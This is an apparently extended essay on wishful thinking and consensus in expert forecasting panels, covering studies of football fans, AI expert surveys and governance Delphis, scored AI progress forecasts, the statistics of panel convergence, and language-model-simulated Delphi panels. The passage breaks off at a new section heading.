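People may rate an outcome they want as more likely for reasons other than wanting it. *Predicting World Cup results* (Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar, 2007) reports an experiment in which participants estimated football teams' chances, and the researchers promised them money if one randomly chosen team won. They gave that team better chances than did participants who would be paid if its opponent won. But the team's estimated chances rose by about as much when the researchers merely drew attention to it, without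 offering money. The prize may have raised the estimates only by making people think about the team.

Wanting an outcome can also make people more pessimistic about it. In one of Krizan and Windschitl's experiments, participants earned more if their teammate won a trivia contest. They were too optimistic about the teammate's chances in easy categories, such as fast food chains, and too pessimistic in hard ones, such as baroque music. People may also lower their expectations to protect themselves from disappointment or to avoid being caught unprepared.

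### Football fans

A few dollars or a lottery ticket may not make people want an outcome very much, so Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, studied people who already had strong preferences. They asked American football fans to predict the games in each of the 17 weeks of the 2008 season, paying up to $3.50 a week for accuracy, and analysed the 386 fans who answered at least 14 times. These fans predicted a win for their favourite team 69 per cent of the time, although those teams on average won exactly half their games.

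Fans were 19 percentage points more likely to predict that a team would win if it was their favourite. The difference was still 16 points after Massey and colleagues allowed for the bookmakers' expectations, the quality of the team and how much the fan knew about it. With experience, fans became better at telling which games their team would win, but they were as optimistic after four months as after four weeks.

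These 16 to 19 points measure how often fans picked their team, so they shouldn't be read as an error in probability. A small change in belief can reverse a pick. A fan who gives the team a 45 per cent chance should predict a loss, but will predict a win if hope adds ten points. Massey and colleagues found the largest bias in close games, where picks reverse most easily. Fans picked their favourite about 70 per cent of the time when its real chance was 50 per cent. Guessing and reversed picks can't explain everything, though, because the optimism also appeared when fans predicted the points margin.

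The fans seem to have believed their own predictions. Massey and colleagues point out that loyalty would not easily explain the whole pattern, since fans were also optimistic about teams they merely liked, and were more optimistic in weeks when they wanted a win more. In *Is Optimism Real?*, Simmons and Massey (2012) promised 770 fans either $5 or $50 for correctly predicting one game. Some fans predicted a game involving their favourite team, and the others a game between two teams they had no strong feelings about. Among those predicting their favourite team's game, 81 per cent said it would win when offered $5 and 76 per cent when offered $50, a difference that could easily be chance.

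Simmons and Massey also looked at only the 313 participants who seemed fully sincere. They rated themselves extremely motivated to be accurate, gave their chosen team more than a 50 per cent chance, expected to be surprised if it lost, and said they genuinely believed it would win. The bias was somewhat smaller among them but still large. Fans who predict out of loyalty might also answer the follow-up questions out of loyalty, so the result with money at stake is stronger evidence.

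### Which designs can tell the explanations apart?

| Possible explanation | Design that tests it | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting an outcome raises its estimated probability | Assign the wish at random, and compare with people whose attention is merely drawn to the outcome | Bar-Hillel and colleagues |
| People come to want what they expect | Ask the same people about both at several points in time and see which answer changes first | Rarely, according to Krizan and Windschitl |
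| The same information shapes both judgments | Compare committed and neutral people judging the same event, allowing for what they know | Massey and colleagues; Simmons and Massey |
| People expect to bring about what they want | Ask about outcomes they cannot influence, or for a conditional forecast that fixes what they do | The experiments that Krizan and Windschitl review |
| People report something they do not believe | Pay enough for accuracy to make insincerity expensive | Simmons and Massey |

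Massey and colleagues asked fans each week how much they wanted a win, but only after the fans had made their predictions. Someone who has just predicted a win may want it more, if only to be right, so the weekly ratings can't fully rule out that the expectation came before the desire.

Foresight panels differ from all of these groups. Their members may care about the outcome as much as football fans do, but they often give probabilities. In games of chance, wishes affect probabilities less than they affect yes-or-no predictions. Panellists also face much less correction. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people restrain their wishful thinking when they know that someone can check the answer. A football fan learns within days whether a prediction was right, but a panellist's forecast of the energy system in 2040 can't be checked until then.

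## What do AI surveys and panels show when they measure both?

In two recent studies, participants rated both how likely certain AI developments were and how good they would be. The results seem to conflict. In a German survey, the AI experts who viewed these developments most favourably also tended to expect more of them to happen. In a European policy Delphi, the experts doubted that the outcomes they most wanted would happen.

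### A survey of experts and the public

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public about 71 things AI might do, from promoting innovation to destroying humanity. Each person rated a random 15 of them on six-point scales. The forecasting question was "How likely is it that this development will occur within the next 10 years", with answers from "will not happen" to "will happen". The preference question was "Assuming this development comes true, would you consider it positive or negative?" Its opening clause is an instruction to set aside any doubts about whether the development will occur.

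The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. On average, the experts rated likelihood at 25 and value at −4, while the public rated them at 13 and −20. A likelihood of 25 means the experts leaned slightly towards "will happen", not that they saw a 25 per cent chance.

Brauner and colleagues then averaged each person's answers and compared people. Among the experts, average likelihood and average value had a correlation of 0.39, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Among the public the correlation was 0.04, which could easily be chance. The averages cover both welcome and unwelcome developments, so an expert who likes AI in general and expects everything on the list, good or bad, also adds to the correlation. The 0.39 therefore doesn't show that experts rated the developments they welcomed as more likely.

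The random draw also complicates the comparison, because no two experts rated quite the same list. An expert who happened to get medical diagnoses and better health would have high averages for both likelihood and value. One who got human extinction and machine consciousness would have low averages for both, even if the two experts agreed about everything. The size of this effect depends on whether the good developments on the list were also the likelier ones. When the researchers compared the 71 developments instead of the people, the correlation between average likelihood and average value was 0.27 among experts and 0.05 in the public.

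If all the experts had held identical opinions, the draw alone would have produced a correlation of about 0.27 between their personal averages. Experts do disagree, which weakens this effect, so the draw probably accounts for only part of the 0.39 correlation. But with just 119 experts, the plausible range for that correlation is 0.23 to 0.54.

The ratings of single developments show how much the 0.27 depends on what the researchers put on the list.

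| In ten years, AI… | Experts: likelihood | Experts: value | Public: likelihood | Public: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | +91 | −92 | +68 | −66 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | +79 | +61 | +47 | +16 |
| supervises our private life | +61 | −67 | +56 | −51 |
| makes our society more sustainable | +32 | +67 | −3 | +8 |
| increases social justice | −13 | +15 | −39 | −9 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −81 | −20 | −43 |

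Experts rated criminal misuse as the most likely and the worst of all 71 developments, and human extinction as the least likely and the second worst. The correlation would have been lower with ten more entries like criminal misuse and higher with ten more like human extinction.

Even a solid correlation among the experts would not establish desirability bias, since the same evidence may make AI look both more capable and more useful. The public's near-zero correlation also doesn't prove that people's wishes had no effect on their predictions. People who expected more of the developments to happen tended to see them as more useful (a correlation of 0.14) but also as riskier (0.21), and these views affect ratings of overall value in opposite directions.

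Comparing people's ratings of one development at a time would be more informative. The data are open, and each development received about 25 ratings from experts and 230 from the public, so other researchers could do this, at least for the public.

### A panel that doubts what it wants

In spring 2024, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran a policy Delphi on European AI governance, which they report in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). They invited 203 people and 29 took part, mostly academics, think-tank staff and officials from the European Commission and Parliament. In the first round, 22 panellists rated eight statements on two five-point scales, from very unlikely to very likely and from very undesirable to very desirable. The organisers didn't ask them to revise these ratings in the second round, so the figures show the panellists' initial opinions, before the group could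 influence them.

One statement was that robust instruments of global AI governance would exist by the end of the decade. Of those who answered, 86 per cent called this desirable or very desirable, but only 28 per cent called it likely or very likely. Ojanen and colleagues call this difference a desirability-probability gap. About half of the other 72 per cent chose "neutral", which could mean an even chance or no opinion, so the 28 per cent figure does not mean that everyone else expected failure.

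The table gives the average rating for each of the eight statements, which are shortened here. The AI Act is the EU's main law on AI, and the AI Office is the European Commission body that helps enforce it.

| Statement | Probability (1–5) | Desirability (1–5) | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up | 4.2 | 1.7 | 2034 |
| The AI Office becomes a powerful enforcer | 3.2 | 3.9 | 2029 |
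| The AI Act's risk-based approach proves future-proof | 3.1 | 3.7 | None |
| Public infrastructure and open-source systems are core to the success of the EU's approach | 3.1 | 4.0 | None |
| Robust global AI governance exists | 2.9 | 4.4 | End of the decade |
| The EU sets up citizen panels or similar mechanisms for AI | 2.8 | 4.1 | None |
| Safety concerns lead to severe limits on ever larger models | 2.7 | 3.3 | "Next few years" |
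| EU rules hinder innovation and drive companies away | 2.6 | 1.9 | None |

Ojanen and colleagues conclude that the most desirable policies seem among the least probable. This fits global governance and citizen panels fairly well, since they had the two highest desirability ratings and below-average probability ratings. It works less well as a general rule, because the statement panellists thought least likely, that EU rules would drive companies away, was an unwelcome one. Across the eight statements, the correlation between average probability and average desirability is about −0.4, but without the first statement it is about +0.6. Eight statements are too few to show whether experts are generally pessimistic about what they want.

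People can also rate an outcome as highly desirable without having to weigh it against others. When the same panellists had to rank five priorities for AI governance, citizen participation narrowly came last. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that doubts about feasibility may have lowered its rank. The panellists may also have thought the other four mattered more.

As of late 2026, hardly any of the eight statements can be checked, because three have deadlines still to come and four have no deadline. The EU could prove the statement about citizen panels right at any time, but nothing could prove it wrong. Even after the deadlines, people could still dispute whether words such as "robust" and "powerful" apply.

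The statement about limits on large models comes closest to a test. Ojanen and colleagues counted the absence of such limits in their panel's favour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later US government order, which suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on 12 June 2026. The order covered only two models from one AI company, so it probably falls short of severe limits on large models in general, but the statement gives no threshold.

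The institute, which studies how to improve forecasting, had just asked its own panel a more exact question: when would the United States, Britain or the EU restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds? The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2030. The June order did not count because both models had already been released.

### How both results can hold

A panel can think the outcomes it wants are unlikely, even if the members who want them most think they are likelier than the other members do. Suppose four panellists rate two outcomes, an international AI treaty and EU citizen panels, scoring desirability from −2 to +2.

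| Panellist | Treaty: desirability | Treaty: probability | Citizen panels: desirability | Citizen panels: probability | Average desirability | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | 40% | +2 | 50% | +2 | 45% |
| B | +2 | 30% | +1 | 40% | +1.5 | 35% |
| C | +1 | 20% | +1 | 30% | +1 | 25% |
| D | +1 | 10% | 0 | 20% | +0.5 | 15% |
| **Whole panel** | **+1.5** | **25%** | **+1** | **35%** | **+1.25** | **30%** |

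In the bottom row, as in the European Delphi, the panel wants both outcomes, expects neither, and thinks the one it wants more is less likely. In the last two columns, as among the German experts, panellists who like the outcomes more also think they are more likely.

The panel in the table could still be engaging in wishful thinking, even though its forecast looks gloomy. If the treaty's real chance is 10 per cent, the panel's 25 per cent is too hopeful, and A has contributed most to the error. If the real chance is 40 per cent, A is right and the others are too pessimistic. Ojanen and colleagues published averages and percentages but not each person's answers, so readers can't tell whether the panel members who wanted an outcome more also thought it more likely.

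### Which way have AI forecasts erred?

*How We're Predicting AI* (Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, 2012) found no evidence, in a collection of 95 dated predictions, for sceptics' long-standing suspicion that people who predict human-level AI place it within their own lifetimes because they hope to see it. If the suspicion were right, older forecasters would expect AI sooner, and many predicted dates would fall shortly before the forecaster's likely death, but neither pattern appeared. The most common prediction was that AI lay 15 to 25 years ahead. The test is indirect because it assumes that the forecasters wanted to see human-level AI, and some may have dreaded it.

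Newer forecasts can be compared with what happened. In *The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, held between June and October 2022, 169 people made forecasts about threats to humanity, including specialists in the relevant fields and superforecasters (people with proven forecasting records). The answers to 38 questions were known by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

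The specialists and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers three AI benchmarks, in mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Across all four, the specialists had given the actual results an average probability of 25 per cent, and the superforecasters 10 per cent. For the Olympiad alone, the figures were 8.6 and 2.3 per cent. In the same tournament, forecasts for climate technology were far too optimistic.

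The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has regularly surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since June 2025. The table shows some of its forecasts alongside two from the tournament. The programming forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and the task-length forecast comes from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The revenue figures come from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

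| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | Specialists $3.50 per kg, superforecasters $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | Specialists 0.60 million tonnes, superforecasters 0.32 million | 0.01 million tonnes |
| Best AI score on a set of hard programming problems | Experts 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
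| Longest software task, in hours of expert work, that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, compared these and other forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone, including himself, had expected slower progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI had reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate of when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. By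 October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

Not all forecasts underestimated progress. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and that most forecasters had correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output yet. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast was about right for two benchmarks, fairly close for two others, and 20 percentage points too low for a cybersecurity benchmark.

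AI progress was at first slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that the scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 had come true at about 65 per cent of the expected pace. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. By November, progress was ahead of the scenario on one measure. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used estimates by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, to calculate that AI was already speeding up AI progress by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later.

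Most of these results concern benchmarks and revenue over a few years. The forecasts that policymakers ask about most, such as when AGI will arrive, remain unscored. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that, in a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, in a single year. They also warn that some AI systems have seen benchmark questions during training, which can inflate their scores.

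### What slow forecasts say about wishful thinking

A forecast that proves too slow is evidence against wishful thinking only if the forecaster wanted fast progress, and none of these studies asked about that. The closest measure is in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, where 57.5 per cent of experts and 69.8 per cent of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42 per cent of the public. If those who expected a positive effect also wanted fast progress, wishful thinking should have made their forecasts faster, and something else must have slowed them by more. But people can expect AI to do good and still want it to advance slowly.

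Wishful thinking can also affect a forecast that turns out too low. Suppose an expert's evidence pointed to a score of 10 per cent on the programming problems, and hope raised the forecast to 14 per cent. The actual score was 33 per cent, so hope would have made the forecast more accurate.

The groups that were more positive about AI also expected faster progress on at least one question. The median superforecaster thought AI would manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. This resembles the pattern among the German experts and could come from hope, knowledge or both. The ranking isn't consistent, because when experts and superforecasters disagree, the experts usually expect more progress.

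The tournament is weaker evidence of wishful thinking than it first appears. Participants expected too much progress in climate technology and too little in AI. Desirability bias would produce this pattern, since most people want cheap clean hydrogen and participants in a tournament about existential risk may well have feared rapid AI progress. But the specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters in both areas, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. This tendency can look like insight or wishful thinking, depending on how the technology turns out.

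AI 2027 predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, even though its writers hoped to be wrong. This doesn't fit the theory that people play down what they fear. Writing a detailed scenario may have made them overconfident.

The forecasters' own explanations suggest a simpler cause, mistakes that people can make without caring how AI turns out. Todd recalls that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last, so he often assumed something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to see that raising a score from 10 to 20 per cent may take no more effort than raising it from 2 to 4 per cent. Epoch AI found that some forecasters had underestimated the cybersecurity results because they did not extend existing trends.

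The misses are also correlated. AI's scores in mathematics, programming and other fields rose together because the same models improved at all of them, so a forecaster who misjudged that one trend would be wrong about a dozen benchmarks. Counting each miss as a separate failure would exaggerate how much they show about forecasters' psychology.

The institute could get better evidence from its expert panel, since it surveys many of the same people repeatedly and could also ask them to rate how desirable each outcome would be.

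## Does agreement in a panel make its forecast better?

Agreement improves a panel's forecast only if the answers become more accurate as they converge. Organisers can see convergence after every round, but for a forecast about 2035 they may wait a decade to learn whether accuracy improved.

### Spread and error

Suppose five panellists forecast what share of large European companies will consult their staff before introducing AI in 2030. All five hope the share will be high. They answer 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 per cent. The organisers share the answers with the panel, and in the second round the panellists answer 45, 48, 50, 52 and 55 per cent. The true figure is 20 per cent.

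The panel's average is 50 per cent in both rounds, which is 30 points too high. Forecasters usually square such errors, so that large misses count for more and errors in opposite directions don't cancel. The group's squared error is therefore 900 both times, and an identity links it to the individual answers:

squared error of the group average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their answers

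The variance is the average squared distance between the individual answers and the group average.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers (%) | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 45, 48, 50, 52, 55 |
| Average squared error of the individuals | 1,100 | 911.6 |
| Variance | 200 | 11.6 |
| Squared error of the group average | 900 | 900 |

The identity holds for any set of answers. Each person's error is the difference between their answer and the group average, plus the difference between the group average and the truth. Squaring this sum produces a cross-term, which averages to zero across the panel because the differences above and below the group average cancel.

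Since variance can't be negative, the squared error of the group average is never larger than the average squared error of its members. This is the main argument for averaging, and the advantage comes from disagreement among the members. In the example, individuals became more accurate between rounds, mostly because the person at 70 came down, but the group average did not, because the variance fell by exactly as much as the members' average squared error. An organiser who scored the panellists one by one would conclude that the second round had helped.

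A larger panel would not remove a bias that all its members share. Suppose a shared wish adds 10 points to everyone's answer, and each person also makes an independent error with a standard deviation of 20 points. The expected squared error of the average is then 100 + 400/n, where n is the number of panellists. It is 180 for 5 people, 120 for 20 and 102 for 200. The contribution from personal errors shrinks as the panel grows, but the 100 that comes from the wish remains. More rounds of feedback won't remove it unless somebody brings up a fact or an argument that goes against the wish, and panellists who all hope for the same thing have little reason to look for one.

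### Who changes their mind

The group average does move if some panellists revise more than others. Suppose the person who said 30 per cent has seen company records and sticks to that answer, while the others move halfway towards 50. The answers are now 30, 45, 50, 55 and 60, the average falls to 48, and the squared error falls to 784. If the person who said 70 is instead the one who doesn't move, the spread shrinks by the same amount, but the average rises to 52 and the squared error to 1,024.

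Experiments have found that convergence sometimes improves a group's estimates and sometimes doesn't. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate the answers to factual questions, such as the length of the Swiss-Italian border, five times each. Students who saw other people's estimates between attempts gave more similar estimates and became more confident, but their collective estimate did not become more accurate.

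Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that social influence could improve a group's average estimate when everyone had the same number of connections. People whose first estimates were more accurate revised less, so they pulled the others towards the truth. In groups built around one central person, the average moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate. Similarly, early laboratory work on Delphi had found that the size of people's revisions depended on how far their estimates were from both the true answer and the group's median.

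These results don't transfer easily to foresight panels, because people have no preference about how long the Swiss border is. Convergence helps when people hold their ground because they know more, but on a question about the future of their own industry, they may do so because they care more about the answer. The self-declared top experts in Tichy's technology surveys, who were more optimistic than the rest, could hold their ground for either reason.

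The evidence on Delphi itself is mostly favourable. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed experiments that compared its accuracy with that of other methods. Some compared Delphi groups with statistical groups, which combine the answers of people who don't interact. Delphi groups were more accurate in 12 of these studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperformed other structured group procedures.

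A count of 12 to 2 is good evidence that feedback often helps, but it doesn't show by how much. Nor does it show that the panels that agreed most were the most accurate, though someone who reads "the experts reached consensus" is likely to assume so. Rowe and Wright warn that the laboratory versions differ from the original method and from one another, for example in the panellists' expertise and the feedback they get. The journal's *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* adds that there are few validation studies and that many leave out the relevant conditions. Rowe and Wright wanted researchers to study how people change their judgments, which is also what matters in the example of the stubborn panellist.

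### From convergence to consensus

Panellists can move towards the median because an argument persuaded them, because they assume the others know more, or because they want to finish the questionnaire. *How to train your oracle* (Dayé, 2018) traces how researchers at RAND nevertheless came to treat convergence as consensus, and continued to do so as they saw Delphi first as a technique, then as a scientific method, and later as a tool for planners and policymakers. Dayé argues that this assumption isn't justified for the third version, which is the one most people use today. That version spread widely, and a critical analysis of Delphi by RAND refers to hundreds of published studies sponsored by companies, governments and universities.

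The rules of the classic Delphi also favour convergence. In the automation study described earlier, only panellists outside the middle half of the answers had to write a justification. A panellist short of time could avoid writing one by moving their answer into that range.

Organisers then need a rule for when to declare consensus. Schifano and Niederberger (2025) cite a definition of it as the "degree of agreement among point predictions aimed at the same target", which does not specify how much agreement is enough. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, call the usual thresholds of 70 to 80 per cent arbitrary and warn that they can hide dissent and the conditions people attach to their answers. They improve on this by also considering whether panellists give compatible reasons, but they still use a cut-off of 75 per cent for "strong" consensus. In the European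 policy Delphi, 86 per cent of those who answered wanted robust global AI governance, which would count as consensus under an 80 per cent threshold but not under a 90 per cent one.

A small change in ratings can also be enough for an item to reach consensus. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) reports a Delphi in which 29 of 48 items had reached consensus by the second round. In the third round, 87.8 per cent of individual ratings stayed the same, but two more items reached consensus after the organisers added concrete examples. For one of them, the interquartile range fell from 1.5 to 1.0. The experts may have agreed all along but interpreted the item differently until they saw the examples. Clearing up such a misunderstanding is a real benefit of repeated rounds, but it adds no knowledge about the future.

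Dropout can produce agreement without anyone changing their mind. If the panellist who said 30 per cent gets tired of being the outlier and leaves after the first round, the remaining answers are 40, 50, 60 and 70. The variance falls from 200 to 125, so the panel looks more united, but its squared error rises from 900 to 1,225. Speed and Metwally cite attrition of more than 90 per cent in some Delphi studies. A high dropout rate doesn't prove that the dissenters left, since busy people leave too. Organisers can check by comparing the first-round answers of those who left and those who stayed.

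### The 272-expert survey of AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports a Delphi survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 kinds of AI risk. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

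They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to address them. The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks in the first scenario, and for five in the second. It was at least 5 per cent for all 24 risks in both scenarios.

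| Chance of catastrophe by 2030, panel average | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (AI races) | 16.6% | 7% |

The other two risks that stayed above 10 per cent were environmental harm, at 12 per cent, and inequality and unemployment, at 11 per cent. Both sets of figures are conditional forecasts, and the second condition is vague. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described it briefly, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

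The 18 and the five are counts of averages, so they don't mean that the experts agreed. Saeri and colleagues applied no consensus rule to these estimates, and report that experts diverged sharply on how likely catastrophe was. An average of 12 per cent can come from ten people who all say 12, or from eight who say 2 and two who say 52. The 10 per cent line is only a reference level, and Saeri and colleagues note that small changes in the definitions of harm could move a risk across it. They had raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion after pilot testing, partly because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year.

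They did define consensus for the ratings of who is vulnerable and who is responsible. At least 90 per cent of answers had to lie within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and a minimum share had to fall on the median itself. That share is given as more than 60 per cent in the main text but more than 50 per cent in the supplement. Consensus was far more common at the top of the scale. Where the median was "extremely vulnerable", 81 per cent of ratings reached consensus, compared with 14 per cent where it was "moderately vulnerable".

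Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. Part of this difference in agreement may come from the rule. If the median is 5 on a five-point scale, at least half the panel chose 5, so the second condition is already met or nearly met. But the median can be 3 even if only a quarter of the panel chose 3.

#### How the answers moved

Saeri and colleagues gave experts feedback in the form of histograms of the group's ratings, one another's comments and summaries of these, at least some of them written by AI. They give no overall figures for how answers changed between rounds, so readers can't tell how much of the agreement came from the feedback. In the comments, one expert described raising the vulnerability of schools to interacting AI agents from minimal to high after considering what others had written. Another read the comments on unreliable AI systems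 and kept the same view of which companies were most exposed.

The survey software filled in each expert's earlier answers. This saved time and probably reduced dropout, but it also made keeping an answer easier than changing it. Stable answers are therefore weak evidence of firm opinions, because tired panellists here leave their answers unchanged instead of drifting towards the median, as they do in the classic Delphi.

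All three rounds were completed by 214 experts, or 79 per cent, which is good retention for a long survey. It would still matter if the 58 who left had mostly thought the risks exaggerated, or mostly thought them understated. The data are public, so other researchers can examine this and how answers changed between rounds.

#### Who was on the panel

The organisers invited people from a database they had compiled, asked participants to nominate colleagues, opened a public form for self-nomination and approached others through professional networks. In the first two channels, where they could track responses, 163 of the 826 people invited took part. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. They chose which risks they knew enough about to rate, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental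 harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

This selects people who study harm from AI. Like the fusion researchers in the earlier example, many may have chosen their field because of what they already believed. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than other experts, and that people may worry most about their own specialism. If the panel shares an overestimate for this reason, three rounds among the same people would not remove it. The published confidence intervals would not reveal it either. The interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4 per cent, reflects how much the average might vary if the panel were a different sample of similar experts.

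But a worried panel can be right. In the tournament discussed earlier, the specialists expected faster AI progress than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts were more accurate. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but this is a loose test because a forecast of 12 per cent would count as consistent with one of 1.2 per cent.

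The five years end in September 2030, and even then the forecast's accuracy will be hard to judge. If 18 risks each have a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes is 1.8, however the risks are connected. Because the risks overlap and probably rise together, the most likely result could still be none, with a small chance of many at once, so having no catastrophes by then would not prove the panel wrong.

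### Panels simulated by language models

Since at least 2023, researchers have also run Delphi surveys in which a language model simulates the experts. These panels are cheap, and nobody drops out. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) used one small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, to simulate every panellist and the organiser over five rounds. Each panellist had a randomly assigned nationality, education and specialism. The study treats the bandwagon effect as negligible on the grounds that the simulated experts don't differ in strength of personality.

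That reasoning overlooks the main problem, which is that copies of one model may hold the same view from the start. They would then agree without the social pressure that leads people on a bandwagon to give up their different views. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) used the same model for 50 "virtual experts" in 40 roles, such as futurist and economist, and credits their diversity with making the forecasts more accurate and robust.

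The precision of a panel's average forecast depends on how correlated the experts' errors are. If every pair of errors has a correlation of r, the average of n experts is as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent experts. With an illustrative correlation of 0.5, 50 experts are equivalent to about two independent ones, and even 5,000 would be equivalent to no more than two. With a correlation of 0.1, 50 experts are equivalent to between eight and nine.

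In *Scalable Delphi*, Tobias Lorenz (not Jan Lorenz of the Zurich experiment) and Fritz (2026) measured how much a simulated panel's forecasts depend on its personas and on the model used. They gave simulated panels of five the same questions about ransomware that a human panel had answered. In the first round, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question, and the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points. After feedback, the gap between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Someone who saw only one model's final round would think the question was nearly settled. They recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models instead.

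The panels' estimates were often good. Panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 predicted how well AI agents had done on three cybersecurity benchmarks, given the results of other agents. Their predictions were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while simple averages of the other agents' scores were off by 12 to 20. Newer models may do better. But this accuracy could come entirely from the model rather than from the number of experts it plays. On another set of questions, replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the panels' estimates by only 2 to 3 points.

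One mistake in the ransomware study resembles the shared wish in the five-person example. The question was about the size of the ransom in cases where victims paid, and the briefing gave a typical payment of $550,000 and a 30 per cent chance that a victim would pay. In each of the two panels, four of the five simulated experts started by wrongly multiplying the two figures to get $165,000. The second round didn't correct this. Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the models' reasoning, reworded the question, and got estimates much closer to the human ones. Both models had made the same mistake, so using several models reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them.

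Other designs require the panel to agree. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had one Google model play five experts on Germany's energy transition. They instructed the experts to argue and not to converge too quickly, but also required a single consensus on every item. Readers can follow each argument in the full transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words, though the same model wrote every side. A footnote mentions that each expert could instead be played by a different model.

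A model can match human experts and still be wrong. Speed and Metwally restricted a Google model to public sources from before each study, and it reproduced 95 per cent of the conclusions in six published expert consensus documents on health. This suggests that a model can predict what a panel will agree on, including any errors the panel shares.

Simulation also makes it easier to confuse forecasts with preferences. After their experts had built the energy scenarios, Ross and Ross had the model simulate a panel of stakeholders, who weighed goals such as public acceptance against the speed of construction and chose a preferred pathway. The model's forecasts about German energy can be compared with what happens by 2050, but the panel's preferences can be checked only by asking the Germans it represented.

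## How do powerful participants and sponsors shift the result?

Averaging a panel's answers gives everyone the same weight, but some people still influence the result far more than others. They can speak first or with authority, so that others adjust towards their view. They can also choose the panel's members, decide what it discusses or define the terms. If the result affects their interests, they can give answers they don't believe. Experiments provide good evidence that the first number people hear and the speaker's status matter. Much of the other evidence comes from case studies, which often show that somebody had a motive and an opportunity to change the result, but not that it changed.

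### The first number

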